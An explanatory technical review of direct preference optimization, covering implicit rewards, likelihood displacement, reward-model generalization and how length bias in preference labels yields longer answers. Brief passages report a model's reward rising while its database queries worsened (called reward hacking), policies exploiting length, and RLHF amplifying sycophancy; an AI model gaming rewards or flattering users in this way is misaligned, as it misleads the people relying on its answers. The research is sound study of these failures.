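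*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes another use of the same decomposition. After a model is trained on labels for whole answers, its token scores can serve as rewards for individual steps, so no one has to label the steps.

How reliable a single token's score is depends partly on when in training it is measured. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 preference pairs and tracked the token scores of 200 examples across 15 checkpoints. They compared the 20% of tokens with the largest absolute scores early in training with the same group late in training, and only 56% of the tokens matched. Chance would give 20%, so the early scores carried some information about the final ones but predicted them poorly.

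Scores also fluctuated more where the reference model was unsure of the next token. The rank correlation between that uncertainty and the variance of the scores over the second half of training was 0.86. Earlier work had found large scores on punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to measuring the scores too early in training. Their measurements show that the ranking stabilizes, but not that the tokens that matter to people end up ranked highest.

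### Why the sign depends on who wrote the answer

The average implicit reward of an answer can be positive or negative, depending on where the answer came from. For answers drawn from the reference model, Rafailov and colleagues give the average as

E over y from π_ref: r̂(x, y) = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is zero at the start of training and below zero once the policy has moved. For answers drawn from the policy itself, the definition of the KL divergence gives the opposite sign:

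E over y from π: r̂(x, y) = +β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Whatever the text so far, the next token's average score is also zero or more if the token is sampled from the policy, and zero or less if it is sampled from the reference model. The reward therefore rises on average over an answer from the policy and falls on average over one from the reference model.

In the earlier example, the policy gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reference model gives each 50%. With β = 0.1, a choice sampled from the policy scores 0.037 on average, and one sampled from the reference model scores −0.051. An answer made up of a hundred such choices therefore has an expected score of about 3.7 if the policy generated it and −5.1 if the reference model did, a difference of almost 9 between answers of the same length.

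The answers in a preference dataset often come from other models or from people. If μ is the distribution of these answers, their average implicit reward is β · (KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π)). This average is positive if training has moved the policy closer to μ than the reference model was, and negative if training has moved it further away.

A long answer does not automatically score higher than a short one, even when the policy wrote both, because the score also reflects how training changed the probability of continuing at each earlier token and of stopping at the end. If training makes the policy half as likely as the reference model to write long answers, without changing their relative probabilities, every long answer has an implicit reward of β · log 0.5, which is negative, whether it runs to 300 tokens or 3,000. If training instead doubles the probability of long answers, they all score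 β · log 2. Any claim that the sum over tokens causes verbosity by itself has to account for both cases.

Because the implicit reward is positive on the policy's own answers, its average over those answers is also a poor measure of progress. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to turn questions into database queries, which can be checked by running them. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on queries alone, its accuracy peaked and then fell during DPO, while the average implicit reward of its own queries kept rising. The queries grew from 173 to 219 characters, and the share that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%.

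Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking because the model's reward rose as its answers got worse. The identity above gives a simpler description. The average reward of a policy's own samples estimates β times its KL divergence from the reference model, so it rises as the policy moves away from that model, whether or not the answers improve. When the training data also included written-out reasoning, the reward levelled off at about the same time as accuracy, and query length hardly changed.

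### Why chosen answers become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of chosen answers as well as rejected ones. The loss still decreases as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall with the first of the two identities. Developers commonly fine-tune the starting model on the chosen answers before DPO, so the reference model comes to resemble the source of those answers. If it matched that source exactly, the average implicit reward of chosen answers would be −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. On the Reddit summaries, the rewards of chosen and rejected answers both declined when training began with this fine-tuning, but the rewards of the chosen answers stayed above zero without it. The formula for other sources allows this, because the policy can still move closer to the chosen answers when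 the reference model does not yet resemble them.

This account is correct about averages, but it cannot be the full explanation. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt at a time, with a single token as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. Much of the lost probability moved to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. But when they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

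Similar drops occurred in models that had not gone through the initial fine-tuning, but the identity does not require the probability of any given answer to fall. A model that already gives "Yes" a 96% probability could have raised it to 99% and still had a negative average implicit reward over all the reference model's answers.

Razin and colleagues call this fall "likelihood displacement" and trace it to similarity between the two answers. A language model represents each token and each stretch of text as a vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Training on a pair pushes the model in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' vectors. If both answers are forms of "no", their shared meaning cancels out, and the remaining difference may point towards something unrelated or even opposite.

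For longer answers, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w and S_l be the sums of the vectors that the model computes before each token of the chosen and the rejected answer. Then

CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

where the dots stand for inner products. A high score predicts that training on the pair will push down the chosen answer. Length enters because these are sums over tokens. In the extreme case where all the vectors are identical, the score is positive exactly when the rejected answer is the longer of the two.

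The displaced probability can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that keeps training the model on the chosen answers.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one token raises the logits of the others in proportion to how likely they already are. The most likely token gains the most, and less likely ones can lose probability even though training didn't directly lower them. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable, which becomes more common as DPO proceeds. Squeezing is compatible with the explanation based on similarity between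 answers, and both mechanisms shift probability to text that appears in neither answer in the pair.

Once a chosen answer starts to become less likely, it rarely recovers. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept falling in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same decline on test pairs, which the model had not trained on. The decline matters most where few answers are acceptable, as in mathematics, because the lost probability is unlikely to go to another correct solution. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics.

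A loss term that keeps training the model on chosen answers can keep their probability roughly constant. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and recorded implicit rewards between −0.072 and 0.052 for chosen answers, while those for rejected answers fell to −14.2, so almost the entire gap came from rejected answers becoming less likely. A large gap in implicit reward is therefore not evidence that the policy has become more likely to write the chosen answer.

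### How well the implicit reward ranks unseen answers

The implicit reward can rank the answers correctly even if both scores fall. The usual test is to count how often the chosen answer scores higher in pairs the model did not see in training (guessing gives 50%).

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same preference pairs. They used three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and three datasets, and tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training dataset, accuracy on the same dataset was 76.6% for explicit rewards and 76.7% for implicit ones. On the other datasets, accuracy was 66.3% for explicit rewards and 63.5% for implicit ones. The explicit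 model did better in over 90% of the comparisons on other datasets, and the largest difference was 7 percentage points.

However, after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, the smallest DPO model was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit model at ranking answers in two other chat datasets.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause by changing the test answers in specific ways. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, a general dataset with preferences from GPT-4, or RewardMATH, a set of mathematical problems. Their average accuracies were as follows:

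| Training data | Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

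The implicit rewards did much worse when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward's reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from a vector that represents the complete answer, so training on one answer also affects the scores of answers with similar vectors. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, "Certainly" may become less likely, even though it means the same, because the probabilities of all possible first words must sum to one.

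One controlled experiment trained explicit reward models and DPO models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the DPO models' implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so DPO training had pushed the scores of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

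In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed vectors, the implicit reward provably does no better than chance on tokens absent from the training data. An explicit reward can succeed on those tokens if the vectors represent meaning well.

The results on mathematics and code are harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues found implicit rewards ahead by 10 points after training on UltraFeedback. But when Lin and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, on the same dataset, the explicit model scored 83% and the implicit one 72% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard collection of tests for reward models. The studies' results also differ on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, where Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most 3 points. Differences in the models, the test sets or the training settings could explain this. Neither study establishes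 which kind of reward does better on new subjects, although the weakness on new wordings has a tested mechanism.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against an older explanation, that a DPO model has the harder task because it has to write good answers as well as recognise them. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On new networks, the DPO models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward models, but never produced a correct route.

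The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model, so a policy can give an answer a high reward and still almost never write it. At β = 0.1, an answer that starts at one in a trillion and becomes 22,000 times as likely earns a reward of 1, but its probability is still only about one in 45 million. The difficulty of writing good answers may still explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO, as Swamy and colleagues propose, but it does not explain the implicit reward's ranking errors.

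*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether rewards rank answers according to a user's stated needs. It contains 1,097 sets of four answers that differ in features such as formality, technical detail and conciseness, and each answer is paired with a prompt that makes it the best of the four. The explicit reward model from Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base. In picking the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25%, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%. The implicit reward was therefore only slightly better than guessing on this test, which varies style while holding correctness fixed. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to real users.

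Poorer ranking can also lead to a poorer policy. Lin and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each prompt, used a reward to select the best and the worst, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. They measured its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, the share of comparisons won after a statistical adjustment for answer length. After two rounds, the win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

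## Why longer answers win in preference data

Both explicit reward models and DPO policies can learn a preference for longer answers from preference labels. In most datasets, the chosen answers are only slightly longer on average, but this average can hide a stronger pattern. People often choose the longer answer when the two differ a lot in length. It is hard to tell whether this is a bias, since longer answers often contain more information.

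### The gap in average length

Park and colleagues measured answer lengths in two datasets with human labels. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The medians were also higher for chosen answers, at 57 against 51 tokens in the conversations and 36 against 34 in the summaries. The differences in means are small compared with the variation between answers, at about a twentieth of a standard deviation in the conversations and about a fifth in the summaries.

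The table compares these datasets with data used in 2025 and 2026. The newer figures come from *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), *PIKA* (2025) and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025).

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic conversations | People | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | +5.2% |
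| Reddit summaries | People | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | +7.7% |
| Data in *Preference learning in shades of gray* | People | 956 characters | 940 characters | +1.7% |
| Tülu 3 | Language-model judge | 443.9 tokens | 441.3 tokens | +0.6% |
| PIKA | Reward model | 5,343 characters | 4,969 characters | +7.5% |
| Skywork | Several combined datasets | 2,057 tokens | 2,337 tokens | −12.0% |

Skywork is the exception, with rejected answers that are longer than the chosen ones. The same is true of the data that *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* built from the output of small language models. The paper attributes this to small models sometimes repeating themselves until they reach the maximum length. A dataset's chosen answers can therefore be shorter even if they weren't chosen for their brevity.

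The average length difference between chosen and rejected answers is also a poor measure of how often the longer answer wins. Suppose the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer in nine pairs out of ten and 180 tokens shorter in the tenth. The average difference is zero, yet the longer answer wins 90% of the time.

Win counts show a much clearer lean toward longer answers in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) looked at judgments where one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, which made up 59% of the total after they removed ties. The longer answer won 73% of these, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. The advantage changed little with the minimum length ratio, from 0.91 at a ratio of 1.25 to 1.05 at a ratio of 3.

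### People, judges and reward models as labellers

The 73% figure does not isolate the effect of length. In the same judgments, answers formatted with Markdown beat unformatted ones by almost the same margin, and longer answers have more room for headings and lists. Some of the longer answers' wins may therefore be due to their formatting or content.

Earlier human data favored longer answers less strongly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the rule "always pick the longer answer" agreed with the labels. The rule agreed 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, a set of human-labeled long answers to questions, and 59.6% of the time on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes determined the preferred answer.

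*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and automated labellers judged the same pairs of answers. For each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a language model rewrote an answer to make it wordier, then rewrote the wordy version into a plain one, so that both answers in the pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote was used. The automated labellers were four reward models and three language-model judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

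The models chose the wordier answer in 60.1% of cases. The study covered length, vagueness, lists, jargon and flattery, and the language-model judges disagreed most with the human majority on length and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human votes and +0.36 with the votes of a reward model. People may therefore like long answers in ordinary data partly for their content, and lose interest when the extra words add little. However, the averages combine five features, so they are weak evidence about length alone.

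The rewriting also changed more than length. In one example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the wordy version also mentions cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. Those details could account for some of the models' preference. But people saw the same details, so the added information cannot by itself explain why the models' preferences differed from theirs.

An older result suggests a much stronger effect when GPT-4 is the judge. Park and colleagues cite a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers. But that comparison was of whole models, and a better model may both win more often and use more different tokens.

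Reward models are another common source of labels, because using them to score many candidate answers takes little effort. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023 depended heavily on length. Within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT and 0.55 on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT reward model predicted 61.5% of human choices, less than 6 percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

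To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues recorded the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in every training pair, over several passes through the data. The difference stayed close to zero for most pairs. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model confidently got right, and the shorter one in pairs it confidently got wrong. This suggests that the reward models relied too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, even though the labels as a whole favoured longer answers only slightly.

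In *PIKA*, a reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the correlation between length and reward was a milder 0.31. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, and *PIKA* concludes that length was not the main factor. That is a fair reading, but the longest answer still won about one and a half times as often as it would by chance, which is 20% with five answers.

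Some of the newest reward models have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. Each problem came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a longer version of the correct answer of about 477. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

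An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length but often picked the correct answer when it was made longer. Several newer models became less accurate when the correct answer was longer, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues link this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. Preference data labeled by one of these newer models could therefore teach a policy to be too brief.

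Some datasets label answers as chosen or rejected by how they were generated, without anyone comparing them. RLCD, the third dataset in Singhal and colleagues' study, gets its rejected answers by adding an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt. The longer answer was preferred in 63.1% of its pairs, more than in either of the other two datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open family of language models, describes a newer version in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers to 200,000 prompts and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answers. Training on these pairs teaches the policy whatever distinguishes the larger model's answers from the smaller one's, including any difference in their usual length.

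### When length carries information

Preferring a longer answer is reasonable when it tells the reader more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats the quality of an answer as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

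In one experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer in different ways, then had GPT-4 compare these answers with its ordinary ones. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length but added no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of unrelated details also lost most of the time. Asking for a thorough answer raised the win rate above 50%, and asking for a concise one lowered it. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, a prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70.2%.

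These results rule out the simplest account, that a judge just rewards word count, but they don't show that the judge values information as a reader would. Hu and colleagues measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is how unpredictable a text is given the prompt, so a surprising but useless detail increases it as much as a helpful one. Threefold repetition is also much easier to notice than the mild padding in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose the longer of two answers while people chose the shorter.

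The preference for longer answers in MultiPref probably reflects both a justified preference for information and a bias towards length, and the 73% figure does not measure how much each contributes.

### How a biased vote enters the loss

Ferrara and colleagues represent bias as an extra score in the labeller's mind. If labeller k has a bias θ_k towards long answers, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

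P(k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) + θ_k · δ(y₁) − r(x, y₂) − θ_k · δ(y₂))

where r is the answer's true reward and δ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. If both answers are long or both are short, the bias cancels. If only one is long, it gains θ_k.

The DPO loss has no bias term θ_k, so anything that affects the votes has to go into the difference between the two implicit rewards. If a long and a short answer are equally good and every labeller has a bias of 1 towards longer answers, they choose the long one 73% of the time. DPO fits these votes by giving the long answer an implicit reward 1 higher, just as it would if the labellers were unbiased and the long answer were better by that amount.

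Collecting more votes does not correct this. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset, and so do opposite tastes. If half the labellers had a bias of 1 towards long answers and half had an equal bias towards short ones, the votes on this pair would split evenly. But a bias that all labellers share does not cancel out, so more data only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

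### Why votes alone cannot separate bias from quality

Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone do not contain enough information to estimate the shared bias and subtract it, so a better loss cannot do this either. For example, suppose answer A is short, B is long, and C is long but contains an error that lowers its reward by 1.5 points. Two explanations predict the same votes. In the first, being long really adds 1 point of reward and the labellers are unbiased. In the second, being long adds nothing and every labeller overrates long answers by 1 point.

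| | Length has real worth | Labellers share a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of B | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of C | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Bias towards long answers | 0 | 1 |
| Votes for B over A | 73% | 73% |
| Votes for B over C | 82% | 82% |
| Votes for C over A | 38% | 38% |
| Long answers from the best policy | 89% | 51% |

The two explanations predict the same votes for every pair, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them, but they lead to different best policies. The last row assumes β = 0.5 and a reference model that gives each answer a probability of one third. Under these assumptions, the best policy writes a long answer 89% of the time if length has real worth, but only 51% of the time if the labellers share a bias. Standard DPO always assumes that length has real worth, because it has no bias term.

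Infinitely many combinations of reward for long answers and labeller bias toward them predict the same votes. Adding any number c to the reward of every long answer and subtracting c from every labeller's bias leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. If the reward and the bias both grow with each extra word, the same exchange works with c applied per word.

The theorem describes every solution that best fits the votes. These solutions differ only in the choice of c and in reward shifts that are equal for both answers in a pair, which DPO cannot detect either. The proof starts from a pair with one long and one short answer. If two solutions predict the same votes, any change in the reward difference between these answers must be offset by an equal change in the bias of every labeller who judged them. Those labellers' biases must therefore all shift by the same amount. If shared pairs link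 all the labellers, directly or through others, the shift is the same for the whole group.

We can therefore use votes to estimate how labellers' biases differ, but not the bias they share. Suppose one labeller's log-odds of choosing the long answer are always 1 higher than another's. Their biases might be 1.5 and 0.5 if length is worth nothing, or 0.5 and −0.5 if it is worth 1, and the difference is 1 in both cases. Hiring more labellers from the same population would not reveal the shared bias, because they would probably have it too.

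Even pairs that differ only in length can't show how much of the preference for longer answers is bias, because the votes reflect the sum of length's actual value and the labellers' bias toward it. Separating the two requires information from outside the votes, and Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased. Without such a set, deciding how much of the preference counts as bias is a normative choice, which their corrected DPO loss makes explicit.

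### Changing the pairs before training

Developers can also make that choice in the data, by removing pairs or adding new ones. The simplest method is to balance the lengths. For every difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer and the shorter answer won equally often. They then trained new reward models:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length correlation before | Length correlation after |
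|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two of the three datasets, but accuracy fell on all three, almost to chance on WebGPT. Some of this drop is expected because the test labels still favoured longer answers. Balancing also discards pairs in which the longer answer won because it was more informative, so it treats length as having no value.

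The effect on policies was just as uneven. On Stack Exchange, a policy trained with PPO against the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the policy trained against the ordinary reward model, and won 57% of comparisons against it. On RLCD, the answers shrank from 94 to 82 tokens, but the policy won only 44%. Language models simulated the human judges in these comparisons, so length bias may also affect the win rates.

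A method that did not target length damaged the reward models less. Singhal and colleagues added pairs that preferred a rejected answer to the right prompt over a chosen answer to a different prompt. These pairs reward relevance, since the losing answer may be well written but has nothing to do with the question. The length correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Results for the policies were again mixed. On WebGPT, answers were 139 tokens long instead of 230, with about the same win rate, but on RLCD they became longer and won less often.

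To counter the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that kept the chosen answer and padded the rejected one. The reward model's disagreement with people on length fell by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. Its average score on RewardBench hardly changed.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) varies length and content separately. It starts with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote versions of the answers with the same content but a different length, and others with different content but about the same length. A classifier then removed rewrites that failed to preserve the meaning.

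These versions allow a direct test of a reward model that prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Kim and colleagues rewrote A at B's length without changing A's meaning. If the model then preferred B, length had probably decided the original comparison. They called a pair length-biased when more than half of such rewrites reversed the preference, and 47.4% of the pairs met this test. That figure describes one reward model on pairs selected because the longer answer had won, so it does not mean that nearly half of all human labels are biased.

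For the biased pairs, they trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content. They tested it on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model ranked 24.9% of these pairs correctly, and the retrained one ranked 49.3% correctly. A second model, trained from a plain language model on the new pairs, reached 50.8%.

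This is a large reduction in length bias, as Kim and colleagues say, but random guessing would also get 50% of these pairs right. The training removed a strong tendency to choose the longer answer without teaching the model to recognise why people had preferred the shorter one. The model's average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, which is also close to chance.

The policies improved much more than those scores suggest. PPO produced answers 45% shorter with the retrained reward model than with the original. The length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and the ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. It is unclear how a reward model so close to chance on both tests could guide a policy this well, so the result needs replication with a stronger reward model.

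All three groups tested these remedies on explicit reward models. The same pairs could be used in the DPO loss unchanged, but the benefit may not carry over. Pairs with the same content at different lengths are essentially paraphrases, and Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards transfer poorly to new wordings. A DPO model might learn to reject the padded sentences in its training data but still favour padding that is worded differently.

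## How a small length gap in the data becomes much longer answers

Park and colleagues trained Pythia on the Anthropic conversations and the Reddit summaries, where chosen answers are only three or four tokens longer than rejected ones. After standard DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. This can happen even if the reward fits the labels perfectly, because the best policy for that reward lengthens its answers by roughly the length gap between chosen and rejected answers divided by β. With β at 0.1, the increase is roughly ten times the gap.

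### Length after standard DPO

Park and colleagues gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model one pass of supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of DPO with β set to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05. They sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and capped each answer at 512 tokens. Smaller values of β gave longer answers, and many answers were far longer than those in the preference data.

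In a longer run on the Anthropic conversations (β = 0.1, two passes through the data), answers became almost twice as long as the fine-tuned starting model's within the first tenth of the first pass. The win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. After that, only length and the KL divergence from the reference model kept rising. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so a win rate that stops improving while answers lengthen is good evidence of length exploitation.

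In one conversation, a user planning to move couches and beds asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The fine-tuned model answers "No." The DPO model, trained with β = 0.1, writes six sentences that mention a $60 driver's manual and the benefits of less plastic packaging. Park and colleagues picked examples in which both models' answers lost to the dataset's answer, so this one doesn't show how common the problem is.

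The size of the effect varies widely. When Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1, average length rose only from 252 to 276 tokens. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues measured increases of 96 tokens for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens for one with 8 billion.

### Why the best policy exaggerates the gap

Imitating the chosen answers would barely change the length. In the Anthropic conversations, chosen answers average about 80 tokens and all answers together about 78, so perfect imitation would add only about 2 tokens. DPO instead uses the preference labels to determine how much reward a longer answer gets, and the policy then moves towards longer answers until the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward.

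Suppose the reference model writes answers of either 50 or 100 tokens, equally often, and labellers choose the longer answer in 55% of the pairs that contain one of each. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the long answer's reward is then 0.2 higher. If the model draws the two answers in each pair independently, chosen answers average 76.25 tokens and rejected ones 73.75, a gap of 2.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.2/β):

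| β | Odds of a long answer multiplied by | Share of long answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 53% | 76 tokens |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 80 tokens |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 94 tokens |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 99 tokens |

At β = 2, the optimal policy has the same average length as the chosen answers. At β = 0.1, the average rises by 19 tokens. Labellers preferred the longer answer only 55% of the time, but that preference is consistent with a policy that writes long answers 88% of the time.

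The same calculation works for a full range of lengths, under four assumptions:

- The reward rises by a small amount γ with each extra token, and nothing else affects it.
- Both answers in each pair come independently from the reference model.
- Labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- Training fits their choices exactly and reaches the optimal policy.

Let s² be the variance of the reference model's answer lengths. If two answers differ by D tokens, labellers choose the longer one with probability σ(γD), which is close to 1/2 + γD/4 when γD is small. On average, the chosen answer in such a pair is therefore γD²/2 tokens longer than the rejected one. The average of D² over independent pairs is 2s², which gives

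gap between chosen and rejected answers ≈ γs²

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(γ|y|/β), where |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If lengths follow a normal distribution, this moves the whole bell curve to the right by γs²/β without changing its width. Substituting the gap for γs² gives

increase in average length ≈ gap / β

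Both the reward per token and the variance have dropped out, so the estimate needs only the gap in the data and β.

A published theorem supports a more general version. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia study why preference training makes models more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. They prove that, under the RLHF objective, the average of any bounded property of the answers rises exactly when that property is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the reference model's answers. When the reward has only a weak effect on the policy, the change is approximately the covariance of the property with the reward, divided by β. (They write 1/β for the quantity called β here.)

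Length is one such property, since every answer has a maximum length. The length gap between chosen and rejected answers equals the covariance of length with reward, to the same approximation. The estimate gap/β therefore applies even if labellers reward things other than length. If they reward information, and informative answers are longer, the gap and the resulting lengthening are related in the same way.

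### Predictions for the two datasets

In the Anthropic conversations, the gap is 3.9 tokens and the standard deviation of length is about 74 tokens. If length alone explained the gap, the reward per token would be about 0.0007, and labellers would choose an answer 100 tokens longer than the other just under 52% of the time. Even with such a weak preference, the formula predicts about 8, 39 and 78 extra tokens at the three values of β.

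The KL penalty does little to prevent this because a change in length alone can produce only a small KL divergence. If lengths are normally distributed, adding 39 tokens to the average produces a divergence of only 0.14, less than half that of changing a 50–50 choice to a 90–10 choice.

The normal distribution describes these conversations poorly, however. With a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 74, it would give 15% of answers a negative length. An exponential distribution, in which short answers are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer, fits much better. With a mean of 78, it has a standard deviation of 78 and a median of 54, which is midway between the medians of the chosen and rejected answers.

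For exponential lengths with mean m, the optimal policy's average length is

new average = m / (1 − γm/β)

With a mean of 78 and a gap of 3.9, γm is 0.05. The table compares the predictions, including those for the Reddit summaries, where the gap is 2.7 tokens and the normal distribution is more plausible.

| | Conversations, normal lengths | Conversations, exponential lengths | Summaries, normal lengths |
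|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the data | 78 | 78 | 37 |
| Predicted at β = 0.5 | 86 | 87 | 42 |
| Predicted at β = 0.1 | 117 | 156 | 64 |
| Predicted at β = 0.05 | 156 | No finite average | 91 |

At β = 0.05, the extra weight on longer answers exactly cancels the decline in their probability under the reference model. Every length becomes equally likely, so the average length has no finite value. With a cap of 512 tokens, the average would be 256. When β is small, the average length therefore depends as much on how common very long answers are in the reference model as on the length gap in the data.

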